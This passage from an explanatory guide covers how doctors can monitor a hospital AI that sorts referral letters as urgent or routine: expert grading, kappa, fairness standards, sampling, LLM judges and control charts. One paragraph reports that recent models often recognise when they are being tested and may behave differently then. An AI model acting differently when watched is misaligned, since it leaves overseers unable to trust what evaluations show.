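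Regrading old letters also lets the doctors correct for unnoticed changes in their own standard. If they mark 20 of 50 old letters urgent in January and 25 of the same 50 in June, part of any rise in the miss rate over those months may come from the change in their standard. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a similar correction, in which researchers collected ratings of research ideas in two waves and used a set of control ideas to estimate how far the raters' standards had moved in between.

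This work takes a lot of experts' time. When the chatbot team asked its experts to read whole conversations, choose the relevant criteria, and give a score and a justification, the task quickly proved too tedious, and the developers took over the grading. If a hospital doesn't set aside time for its doctors to do this work, its engineers may likewise end up deciding what counts as urgent.

### Reading free text in bulk

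Anyone can count how many letters an AI marks urgent or routine. If the hospital's AI also writes a sentence explaining each decision, the doctors have 1,000 explanations a week, and they must decide what they want from the explanations before they can count anything in them.

In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who face this problem with language models. The interviewees typically sampled five to ten outputs to get a sense of a model, and found long lists of text overwhelming. They cared about the typical output, the spread and the outliers, but had no agreed way to measure these in text. One wondered whether to call a set of stories similar when their plots varied but they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

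Side-by-side software tools such as EvalLM can help by showing the outputs of different models or instructions together and comparing them on criteria that the user supplies. According to *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), criteria drift limits the usefulness of such tools, because users have to know their criteria before they start. The paper's own tool, Attune, starts from examples and looks for what outputs with the same score have in common and what separates them from outputs with other scores.

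Other tools group outputs by theme. *CLEAR* (2025) collects the faults that an AI judge finds in individual outputs and reports which ones recur. At the hospital, such a tool might report that 60 of the AI's explanations mention only the patient's age. Sanchez and Yu recommend this grouping because experts can then review a recurring line of reasoning once instead of in every case.

An overview can also hide details. Reif and colleagues built GROVE, which draws many outputs as one branching diagram and merges shared words into a single path. In three experiments, online volunteers acted as game designers and used both the diagram and a plain list.

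| Task | More accurate with | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more varied | Diagram | 12 percentage points |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | List | 6 percentage points |
| Find specific differences between two sets of 20 | List | 10 percentage points |

Most participants liked the idea of having both displays. The texts were short descriptions of monsters and places, and the comparison leaves out 29 of the 131 participants, who ran out of time on one display. Still, the results suggest that doctors should use an overview to see how varied the explanations are, and read the sentences themselves to find out what is wrong with them.

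### Maps for writing rules

Lam, Bigham and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Maps*, also let people write rules based on the overview. Their tool, Policy Projector, shows each output as a dot on a map, with similar texts close together. A policy writer who notices a cluster gives it a name and a short definition, and a language model finds the other cases that fit. The writer then combines these concepts into if-then rules, which can block an output, add a warning, or steer the model toward or away from something.

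A doctor who explored the hospital's routine pile in this way might find a cluster of explanations that all mean "known condition, stable". The doctor then reads some of the letters and sees that a few patients also have a new symptom. The doctor defines two concepts, "long-standing condition" and "new symptom", and writes a rule that if a letter describes both, the AI must warn that a doctor should read it.

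Lam and colleagues tested the tool with 12 Apple employees who worked on the safety of AI features. The participants examined 400 messages, many of them offensive or violent, along with summaries by a small language model. They first looked for gaps in a standard list of harms, and four found none. With the map, all 12 found new gaps. In hour-long sessions, they wrote 24 policies using 43 concepts, 31 of which they defined themselves. One participant objected to blocking summaries of violent messages, because someone who receives a threat needs to know about it.

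Eleven of the 12 found the tool helpful for writing policies. But they worked for the company that built it, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether their policies were better than what they would have written in a shared document.

The tool's suggestions were incomplete. When the researchers removed eight of 18 known categories of harm from a dataset, the tool recovered 40% of them in one run and 73% over three runs. Doctors who rely only on the themes it suggests could therefore miss a whole type of problem.

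Experts also cannot treat the tool's counts as exact. In a test of ten concepts, only 67% of the cases that the language model assigned to a concept belonged there. The model found 99% of the true cases in the test sample. However, the sample included most of the cases the model had flagged and only about one in 20 of the rest, so it could easily have left out cases the model missed.

### Agreement between experts

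Two of Lam's participants each created a concept called "bullying". One defined it as hateful content meant to make a person feel bad, and the other as content that affects the user's mental health. Experts can agree on a word and still sort cases differently, so they need to grade the same cases separately and compare the results.

Suppose doctors A and B each grade 100 letters from the reference set.

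| | B: urgent | B: routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: urgent** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: routine** | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 letters, but some of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each doctor marked the same share of letters urgent but chose them at random. Both would say "urgent" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of letters and "routine" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, so *p*ₑ is 0.60. Kappa is therefore 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In Lam and colleagues' test of ten concepts, two of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.79 with each other, while the language model reached 0.67 with one and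 0.73 with the other.

Kappa is most useful when one answer is rare. Suppose A and B now read 100 letters from the routine pile. Each finds three that should have been urgent, but only one letter is on both lists. Kappa is only 0.31, even though they agree on 96 letters. Both doctors would report a miss rate of 3%, so a manager who saw only the two rates would think they agreed completely. If a miss counts only when both doctors see it, the rate is 1%, which is within tolerance. If one doctor is enough, it is 5%. The hospital has to choose between these rules before it measures anything.

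The doctors should then discuss the letters they graded differently. Sometimes one of them has overlooked a line about weight loss, and rereading settles it. Sometimes the rule is unclear, for example because nobody has said whether the two weeks begin when the family doctor writes the letter or when it arrives. The doctors can then reword the rule and grade again.

Other disagreements are about values. A may think a patient whose back pain keeps them from working should be seen within two weeks, while B thinks this would be unfair to sicker patients. Both have read the letter properly and understood the rule. More training won't resolve their disagreement, and a majority vote, which Shankar and colleagues suggest for inconsistent grades, would only show which view is more common among the doctors who voted.

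Someone with the authority to set the hospital's priorities should decide, after hearing from patients as well as doctors. Until then, the doctors can mark such letters as disputed in the reference set and report the miss rate under both views. If the rate is 0.8% under B's view and 1.9% under A's, whether the AI is within tolerance depends on which view is used.

### Whose standard of fairness?

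Fairness between groups often raises such disputes, even when everyone accepts the figures. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) discuss an AI that selects candidates for job interviews. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) use the same example to ask whose standard an overseer should follow.

Ten women and ten men apply, and the AI invites three of the women and four of the men. The women's selection rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, a ratio of 75%. The AI's supplier has set a minimum ratio of 80%, so the result is unfair by that standard. If the employer invites one more woman, both rates are 40%.

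No set of seven invitations could have passed. The most even split of seven between ten women and ten men is four and three, which gives a ratio of 75%. If the AI had invited 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio would be the same, but the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and one more invitation would hardly change the ratio. Experts who adopt such a threshold should therefore state the smallest number of cases to which it applies.

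The 80% figure resembles a US employment rule, under which federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints the regulation, which leaves room for exceptions. EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics and more on context and the judgment of courts.

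Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an overseer in the EU would have to consider that law and would not be bound by the supplier's threshold. The employer might also look at the seven invitations and judge the process fair. Suppose only three women and four men were qualified. The AI then invited every qualified candidate, and any fourth woman it invited would have been unqualified. Someone has to decide whether fairness means similar invitation rates for all applicants or only for the qualified ones.

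The hospital faces the same choice if men and women are not equally ill. Suppose 300 letters are about men, 45 of them urgent, and 700 are about women, 55 of them urgent. If the doctors require the AI to mark 10% of each group as urgent, it can mark only 30 letters about men. At least 15 urgent letters about men then go to the routine pile, which puts the overall miss rate at 1.7% or more, above the tolerance.

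They could instead require the AI to catch the same share of urgent letters in each group. Suppose it catches 41 of the men's 45 urgent letters and 50 of the women's 55, or 91% of each. Even with no false alarms, the miss rate among letters it marks as routine is 1.5% for the men and 0.8% for the women, because urgent letters are more common among the men. To make the miss rates equal, the AI would have to catch a larger share of the men's urgent letters than of the women's. The doctors can explain what each standard would mean for patients, but the hospital's leaders should choose one and put it in the written pattern, since they have to answer for it to both groups.

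## Sampling and grading outputs

The hospital's doctors can't read all 900 letters that the AI marks routine each week, so they have to choose some. To estimate the miss rate, they need to choose at random, so that every letter has the same chance of selection, including those that nobody had any reason to suspect.

But a random sample contains few letters from small groups. If 120 of the 900 routine letters are about children, a random sample of 300 will include only about 40 of them. The doctors can draw a stratified sample, which takes a set number from each group, say 150 letters about children and 150 about adults over a few weeks. Suppose they find three misses among the children's letters (2%) and one among the adults' (0.67%). Adding these up gives four in 300, or 1.3%, which is too high because children's letters make up half of the sample but only 13% of the pile. Weighting each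 group by its real share gives 0.13 × 2% + 0.87 × 0.67%, or about 0.8%.

Experts can find faults more efficiently with a targeted sample. They could read the 50 letters on which the AI was least sure, or look up patients who turned up in the emergency department a week later. But they can't estimate the overall miss rate from a targeted sample. If those 50 letters contain four misses, the week's 900 letters contain at least four, but the other 850 could contain none or 40.

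These letters should all come from the AI's everyday work, because a model may behave differently in a prepared test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models often suspect they are being tested, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

### How many letters to read

Suppose the doctors read 300 randomly chosen letters marked routine and find no misses. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give a rule for such cases, written for surgeons who reported operations without complications. If an event hasn't happened in *n* cases, with *n* over 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. For 300 letters, the limit is about 1%.

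This "rule of three" follows from the chance of a clean sample of size *n*, which is (1 − *r*)^*n* if the miss rate is *r*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At a miss rate of 1%, a sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of being clean.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups. If 40 of the 300 letters are about children, a clean result only limits the miss rate for those letters to about 7.5%. The rule also assumes a thorough search, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check whenever a study reports no harm. If the doctors overlook 30% of misses, as the radiologists did when cancers were rare, 300 letters provide only as much evidence as 210 checked thoroughly, and the limit rises to 1.4%.

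The test can also easily fail a good system. An AI with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half of what the doctors tolerate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 300 letters without a miss. A larger sample that allows a few misses is fairer to such systems. Under each plan in this table, an AI with a true miss rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Letters read | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.2% | Hours at three minutes a letter |
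|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% | 55% | 15 |
| 630 | 2 | 39% | 87% | 32 |
| 1,050 | 5 | 57% | 98% | 53 |
| 1,700 | 10 | 76% | Over 99% | 85 |

If the AI is only slightly better than the tolerance, the doctors need to read many letters to show it. If it is much better, 630 letters are usually enough. The doctors might spread 1,050 letters over a quarter, at about 81 a week, but two good months would then dilute the evidence of a fault that began in the third.

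The doctors have to choose the plan in advance. If they start with 300 letters, find a miss and keep reading until the result fits one of the larger plans, a bad AI gets several chances to pass, and the overall risk of accepting it exceeds 5%. Failing the test doesn't prove that the AI is over the limit, because an AI with a true rate of 0.33% would average one miss in 300 letters.

### Letters that nobody questioned

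Suppose the nurses who book appointments can move a letter from the routine pile to the urgent one. One week they move 12 of the 900 letters that the AI marked routine, and the doctors find that the nurses were right about five. Those five alone would make the miss rate 0.6%, but nobody has checked the 888 letters that the nurses accepted. If the doctors grade a random 222 of these, a quarter, and find one miss, the 888 probably contain about four, which brings the total to nine and the miss rate to 1%. An estimate based on one miss is rough, but leaving out the accepted letters would mean assuming that the nurses never overlook an urgent letter.

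The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, warns against the same mistake in its guidance on evaluating diagnostic tests. Some researchers compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and use a third test only to settle disagreements. Because the first two tests can agree and both be wrong, the FDA wants researchers to check at least some of the agreeing cases too, against a trustworthy reference.

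It also recommends that experts establish the correct answers independently of the new test's results, since a standard that uses those results will tend to favor the test. This is another reason to hide the AI's answer from the hospital's graders. Removing the word "routine" from each letter isn't enough if they know the whole batch came from the routine pile. Someone should mix in letters from the urgent pile, perhaps 100 for every 300, and leave those out when calculating the miss rate. Seeing urgent letters more often should also make the graders less likely to stop looking for them. Doctors grading the AI's written explanations, however, can't avoid seeing what it decided.

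The graders also should not set aside letters that are hard to judge. The FDA notes that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look more accurate than it is in use.

### Outcomes that come late or never

Waiting to see which patients turn out to be seriously ill would rely less on opinion than grading does, but the hospital finds out much sooner for some patients than for others. If the AI marks a letter urgent, a specialist sees the patient within two weeks and can tell whether it was a false alarm. A patient whose letter is marked routine may wait for months, move away or pay for a private appointment.

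This is the problem of selective labels, where the decision made in a case determines whether people see the true outcome. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, say it is common in work ranging from diagnosing patients to predicting reoffending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have come back to court.

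Suppose that after six months the hospital knows what happened to 600 of one week's 900 routine patients, and that six of those patients' letters should have been marked urgent. The miss rate for all 900 could be anywhere from 0.7%, if none of the other 300 letters should have been marked urgent, to 34%, if all of them should have been. It would be 1% if the 300 were like the 600, but the hospital can't assume this, because patients who got worse may have been more likely to come back, or more likely to go elsewhere.

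*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how to get a single estimate under two assumptions. Cases that look alike in the records must carry the same risk whether or not their outcomes are known, and every kind of case must include some with known outcomes. The first assumption fails if the person who made the decision knew something that isn't in the records, such as a nurse who heard a patient struggling to breathe on the phone and brought the appointment forward. The paper can then offer only partial results for certain measures. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) also warns that ignoring such knowledge leads to misleading evaluations. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant.

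*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes using experts' judgments where the experts consistently agree. It tested this in simulations modeled on a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if someone decides to look into the call. Combining known outcomes with these judgments worked best in every simulation except the one representing the method's known weakness. Experts who share a bias also agree with one another, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

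Even complete outcome data can mislead, because the AI's decisions affect the outcomes. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) calls this performativity. If the AI marks a patient's letter as urgent and the resulting appointment prevents a stroke, the patient stays well and the urgent rating looks like a false alarm.

So the doctors will have to rely on grading for most purposes. Grading is also the fairer test of whether the AI followed their rule, because a patient with a mild cough may turn out to have cancer even though any doctor would have marked the letter routine. But the doctors should still look up the patients' outcomes a year later. If several patients whose letters they themselves graded routine have become seriously ill, the rule may be wrong.

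### Building an AI judge from experts' standards

Fifty hours of reading each quarter is a lot to ask of doctors, and an AI judge could read every letter. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, an organization that evaluates AI models, builds such judges.

1. Senior practitioners look at real AI outputs and explain what they noticed and what would have changed their minds.
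2. A small internal team turns the interviews into written standards, each with a rating scale and space for reasons.
3. Other experts apply the standards to a set of outputs without seeing one another's grades. A senior expert settles disagreements, and the team rewrites any standard that keeps causing them.
4. Engineers adjust the judge until it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

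The standards are fixed before the fourth step begins. The engineers may change the judge to fit the experts' grades, but they may not change the grades to fit the judge. This prevents criteria drift that would make the judge look better than it is.

Forum AI then runs two tests. In the first, two experts who didn't write the standards grade the same outputs. Their agreement should reach 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The second test compares the judge with the experts' settled answers, using a score called F1. For a single category, F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's flags that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it flags:

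F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The target is an F1 above 0.70. Goldfarb and colleagues tried the method on AI answers about news and politics. One judge classified the sources the answers cited, and another decided whether each answer was politically neutral and, if not, which way it leaned.

| What was graded | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against experts (F1) | Test cases |
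|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source (six categories) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 146 |
| State-controlled source or not | 0.69 | 0.97 | 147 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 | 159 |
| Political lean (three categories) | 0.65 | 0.79 | 99 |

The judge passed every time, while the experts fell just short on political lean. These F1 scores are averages weighted toward common categories. When every category counts equally, the score for type of source drops from 0.81 to 0.75, so the judge did worse on some of the rarer types. Missed urgent letters will be the rarest category for a hospital, so it should ask for the score on those alone.

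In another test, Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build source-quality judges without the experts' standards. The agents saw examples but no expert grades, and had one round of revision. The expert-guided judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex's judge and 0.03 for Claude Code's. Since the expert-guided judge also ran on Claude Code, a weaker model can't explain the gap.

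But the experts had defined what counted as a bad source, and the other two judges didn't have that definition. The expert-guided judge had also been tuned repeatedly on graded examples. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the long interviews and how much a page of clear definitions would have achieved.

Even the expert-guided judge's rankings of whole answers matched the experts' only loosely, with a correlation of 0.37. The correlations for the unguided judges were 0.14 and 0.16. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of experts might set different standards, and that a healthcare judge would need its own experts and standards. The hospital's doctors would have to do most of this work.

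### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the hospital's judge reads all 900 routine letters and flags 45 of them, or 5%, as misses. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 80% of the real misses. Its specificity is 97%, so it wrongly flags 3% of the letters that belong in the pile. If θ is the true miss rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity, the share of letters it flags is

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

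Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. At the hospital, θ is 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%, which means about 23 missed letters. The judge flags about 19 of them, along with 26 letters that are fine, so about 42% of its flags are correct.

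The estimated miss rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. It falls to about 1.3% if the specificity is 96% instead of 97%, and to zero if it is 95%, because a judge with 95% specificity would flag 5% of a pile that contained no misses.

Few hospitals will know their judge's specificity that precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point, and checked it on 164 pairs graded by people. GPT-5.4 was right on 61 of the 70 matching pairs and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs, for a specificity of 96.8%. With only 94 non-matching pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. If the hospital calibrated its judge on equally few letters, 45 flags could mean a miss rate of zero to about 5%. The study accounted for this uncertainty by recalculating its results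 10,000 times with resampled papers and redrawn error rates.

The doctors might do better to use their grades directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two uses of the same number of human grades. People can use them to measure an LLM judge's errors and then correct the judge's count over a very large set of outputs, or they can grade a random sample and ignore the judge. By the paper's formula, a judge with 97% sensitivity and specificity gives a more precise estimate only if the true rate is between about 3.4% and 96.6%. For the judge to improve the estimate of a 1% miss rate, its sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 99%.

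They also tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. None was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, although the older GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark. Newer models may do better, but the hospital would have to test them on its own letters to find out.

A judge does have the advantage that the hospital can reuse its calibration. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the miss rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a calibration for a different model relies on the same assumption. Suppose an update to the hospital's AI leaves the miss rate at 2.6% but makes the misses subtler, so that the judge now catches only half of them. With the old calibration,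 the estimate would fall to 1.6%, and the doctors would think the update had helped. They should therefore recalibrate the judge after every major update, using letters that the new version has sorted.

The judge is more useful for finding misses. If the doctors read the 45 letters it flagged, they will find about 19 misses, whereas 45 randomly chosen letters would contain about one. They would still not see the four or five misses that the judge didn't flag, possibly because it tends to overlook the same things as the AI.

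A judge can also refine a random sample that the doctors have graded themselves. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method that starts with the experts' own estimate and uses the judge to correct for an unrepresentative draw:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the whole pile − judge's rate in the sample)

λ determines how much weight the judge gets, and analysts choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose the doctors grade 300 letters from a quarter's routine pile and find a miss rate of 1%. The judge flags 4% of those 300 letters but 5% of the whole pile, so the sample probably contained slightly too few misses. If λ is 0.4, the estimate rises to 1.4%. If the judge's flags had little to do with the doctors' grades, λ would be near zero and the judge would hardly affect the result. The 300 letters must be a random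 sample of that pile. Lee and colleagues found that a simpler version of this method gives biased results when the expert-graded cases have a different underlying rate from the full set. That would happen if the doctors used their reference set of borderline letters.

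## Dashboards and control charts

Grading a sample of letters gives the hospital's doctors a few new figures every week. A dashboard shows these figures on one screen, along with those from earlier weeks and counts that the hospital's computers can make without anyone reading a letter.

| Measure | At the hospital | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input mix | Shares of chest, skin and other letters | Whether the AI is getting different work | Whether it does that work well |
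| Output rate | Share of letters marked urgent | Whether the AI has started to sort differently | Whether it picks the right letters |
| Graded error rates | Misses among 81 random routine letters a week | How often the AI is wrong | Small changes, unless doctors wait for months |
| Calibration | How many letters with a 5% score were urgent | Whether the AI's scores are realistic | Whether it can separate urgent letters from routine ones |
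| Subgroup results | Miss rate for each specialty | A fault that affects one group | Much about groups with few letters |
| Overrides | Letters that nurses move to the other pile | Where staff disagree with the AI | Mistakes that staff accept |

The doctors need to know the mix of incoming letters to interpret the share that the AI marks urgent. Suppose a normal week brings 150 chest letters, 250 skin letters and 600 others. At the expected rates of 20%, 4% and 10%, the AI should mark 30 + 10 + 60 = 100 letters urgent. If a week in January brings 300 chest letters, 250 skin letters and 450 others, it should mark 60 + 10 + 45 = 115. If the AI marks only 100 letters urgent that week, its overall rate is still the usual 10%, but it has probably marked about 15 too few.

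The dashboard should show every graded error rate with the number of letters it is based on. If the doctors find no misses among a week's 81 letters, the dashboard will show a miss rate of 0%, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. Suppose the hospital's AI scores every letter for how likely it is to be urgent. In a typical week, 800 of the letters it marks routine score about 0.5% and the other 100 about 5%. If the scores are realistic, the routine pile contains nine misses (urgent letters marked routine), four in the first group and five in the second. The doctors check this by grading all 200 of the 5% letters from two weeks, which should include about ten urgent ones. If they find 24, the AI is too confident that such letters can wait, and the routine pile probably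 contains 16 misses a week.

An AI can be well calibrated and still be useless. One that gave every letter a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated in a normal week, but nobody could use its scores to sort the letters.

### What overrides can and can't show

Overrides are easy to count because the booking system can record every letter that a nurse moves. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a monitoring system that relies partly on such records. The term "AI epidemiology" refers to the researchers who linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing large numbers of people, decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism. Similarly, an institution might find out where its AI goes wrong without knowing how the model works.

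For every exchange between an expert and an AI, software would record eight things:

- the task
- the AI's recommendation
- the AI's reasons
- how much harm a mistake could do
- an AI judge's score for whether the recommendation follows policy
- the judge's score for whether evidence supports the reasons
- whether the expert overrode the AI
- what the expert used instead

Tempest-Walters considers the last of these the most valuable to an institution, because it shows what experts prefer as well as where they disagree. If nurses moved 60 letters to the urgent pile in a quarter and 25 of them were about falls in patients on blood thinners, the doctors would know which letters to look at first.

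The number of overrides is much less informative, because it depends on the staff as well as on the AI. At two hospitals, for example, the nurses each move eight letters a week, all correctly.

| | Accurate AI, attentive nurses | Worse AI, inattentive nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters that the AI marks routine | 10 | 40 |
| Share that the nurses catch | 80% | 20% |
| Overrides | 8 | 8 |
| Urgent letters left in the routine pile | 2 | 32 |

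A dashboard that shows only overrides would look the same at both hospitals. If overrides fell by half over a year, it wouldn't show whether the AI had improved or the nurses had stopped reading. To find out, the doctors have to grade a random sample of the letters the nurses accepted. They can also compare nurses. If the system assigns letters at random and one nurse overrides 3% of them while another overrides 0.2%, the AI can't be the reason for the difference.

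Tempest-Walters names two further problems with override rates. Experts in the proposed system see the judge's scores, and a low score may prompt an override they wouldn't otherwise have made. They also examine high-stakes cases more closely, so overrides may be more common there even if the AI does no worse. The design creates another problem, because it flags an output for review only if at least one of the judge's two scores is medium or low. If both are high, the expert just confirms the output, so mistakes the judge overlooks will seldom appear among the overrides.

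So far, the proposal has had only a small demonstration. Tempest-Walters had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 57 treatment plans twice. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists had each written one plan for each of 19 fictional rheumatology cases. The policy scores matched across the two runs for 84% of the plans, and the evidence scores matched for 81%. Gemini gave high scores for following the guidelines to 68% of the specialists' plans, 47% of GPT-4's and 37% of GPT-3.5's. On evidence, the specialists scored no better on average than GPT-3.5 and slightly worse than GPT-4.

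Tempest-Walters explains that the specialists gave brief reasons and relied partly on evidence from outside the guideline, which the judge could not credit. A hospital that used these scores could therefore give its best doctors lower marks because they know more than the guideline covers. The demonstration also treated the specialists' published plans as the corrections, rather than using live overrides. Tempest-Walters leaves it to later studies to determine whether override patterns reveal faults in working AI systems.

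### Building a control chart

The doctors also have to decide which changes on the dashboard deserve their attention. In *Statistical Process Control*, Mohammed uses handwriting to explain the problem. Someone who writes the letter "a" seven times with the same pen and hand gets seven slightly different letters, and it would be a mistake to look for a reason why the fourth is rounder than the fifth. If the writer switches hands, the next "a" looks obviously different, and it makes sense to look for the reason. Statisticians call the ordinary variation common cause and the unusual variation special cause.

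Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Laboratories, developed control charts in the 1920s to separate the two. A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits showing how far chance alone would usually move it. The hospital can build one for a proportion, such as the share of letters marked urgent, as follows.

1. Collect the weekly figures for a period when the AI was working normally. Mohammed puts the usual minimum at 20 to 25 points.
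2. Divide all the urgent letters in that period by all the letters. If the AI marked 2,500 of 25,000 letters urgent, the rate is 10%, and the doctors draw the center line there.
3. Calculate the standard deviation, which measures how much the weekly rate typically varies by chance. If *p* is the center line and *n* the number of letters in a week, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).
4. Draw limits three standard deviations above and below the center line.
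5. Plot each new week, and look for a cause when a point falls outside the limits.

| | Whole hospital | One clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Letters a week | 1,000 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 0.95 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Limits | 7.2% and 12.8% | 1% and 19% |
| A week with 14% urgent | Signal | Noise |

If the AI is expected to mark 10% of letters urgent, a rise to 14% across the whole hospital almost certainly means something has changed. In one clinic with 100 letters, the same rise is only four extra urgent letters, and the doctors should not act on it. When the number of letters varies from week to week, the control limits have to vary too.

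Control limits calculated from a single department's real data can be very wide. Mohammed, Worthington and Woodall, in *Plotting basic control charts*, chart deaths among patients admitted with a broken hip over 24 quarters. Of 1,406 patients, 345 died, or about 25%. The first quarter had only 56 patients, so its limits run from about 7% to 42%. No quarter fell outside its limits. A death rate of 25% may still be too high, but to lower it the hospital would have to change how it treats these patients in general, rather than look for what went wrong in a particular quarter.

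Control limits also differ from the doctors' tolerance, because the limits reflect the AI's past performance rather than what the doctors will accept. An AI with a steady miss rate of 3% could stay inside its control limits for years while exceeding the 1% tolerance every week, so the chart needs a separate line for the tolerance.

### Why three standard deviations?

If a process is stable and its results follow the normal distribution, about one point in 370 falls outside limits of three standard deviations. A weekly chart with these limits would give a false alarm about once every seven years, compared with about once every 22 weeks for limits of two standard deviations. Shewhart chose three standard deviations largely from experience. According to *Understanding SPC Charts*, a chapter of an online textbook on statistical process control, he defended the choice by saying that such limits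 "work".

Mohammed and colleagues treat the width of the limits as a judgment about which error does more harm. Narrower limits lead people to investigate more chance events but overlook fewer real changes. An unnecessary investigation of the miss rate might take the hospital's doctors an afternoon, while overlooking a real rise delays urgent patients every week. The doctors might therefore prefer narrower limits for the miss rate than for the mix of letters.

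Points inside the limits can also form a signal. One common rule is to investigate when eight points in a row fall on the same side of the center line. A stable process does this in any given eight consecutive weeks with a probability of 2 × (1/2)^8, or about 0.8%. Each added rule produces more false alarms.

These calculations assume that every letter is equally likely to be urgent and that letters don't affect one another. Neither is quite true at a hospital. During a flu outbreak, many similar letters arrive together, and the weekly rate will vary more than the formula predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. The hospital can widen the limits to allow for it, but Mohammed and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain the extra variation. If winter is the reason, the doctors could compare January with earlier Januaries.

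Figures can also vary too little. Mohammed and colleagues retell a story from the statistician W. Edwards Deming about inspection results that stayed too close to the center line. The inspector was afraid to record the true failure rate and made up figures just below the permitted level. At the hospital, the doctors grade about 350 routine letters a month. Chance alone would move the monthly count of misses between about zero and seven, so if the doctors record exactly three every month for a year, someone should ask how they are grading. They may be deciding doubtful cases in the AI's favor whenever a fourth miss would exceed the tolerance.

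### Catching small changes that last

An ordinary control chart detects big jumps well, but it can miss a small, lasting change for a long time because it compares each week's figure with the limits separately. If the share of letters marked urgent drops from 10% to 9% and stays there, the hospital's weekly chart will take about a year on average to show a point below the lower limit of 7.2%.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations. The doctors expect 100 urgent letters a week and want to detect a lasting fall to 90. Each week, they subtract the count from 100, subtract another five (half of the fall they want to detect) and add the result to a running total. The total never goes below zero, so high counts in earlier weeks can't offset a later fall. The doctors investigate when the total passes 47, which is about five standard deviations of the weekly count.

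| Week | Letters marked urgent | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 86 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 93 | 2 | 15 |
| 4 | 84 | 11 | 26 |
| 5 | 102 | −7 | 19 |
| 6 | 88 | 7 | 26 |
| 7 | 85 | 10 | 36 |
| 8 | 92 | 3 | 39 |
| 9 | 83 | 12 | 51 |

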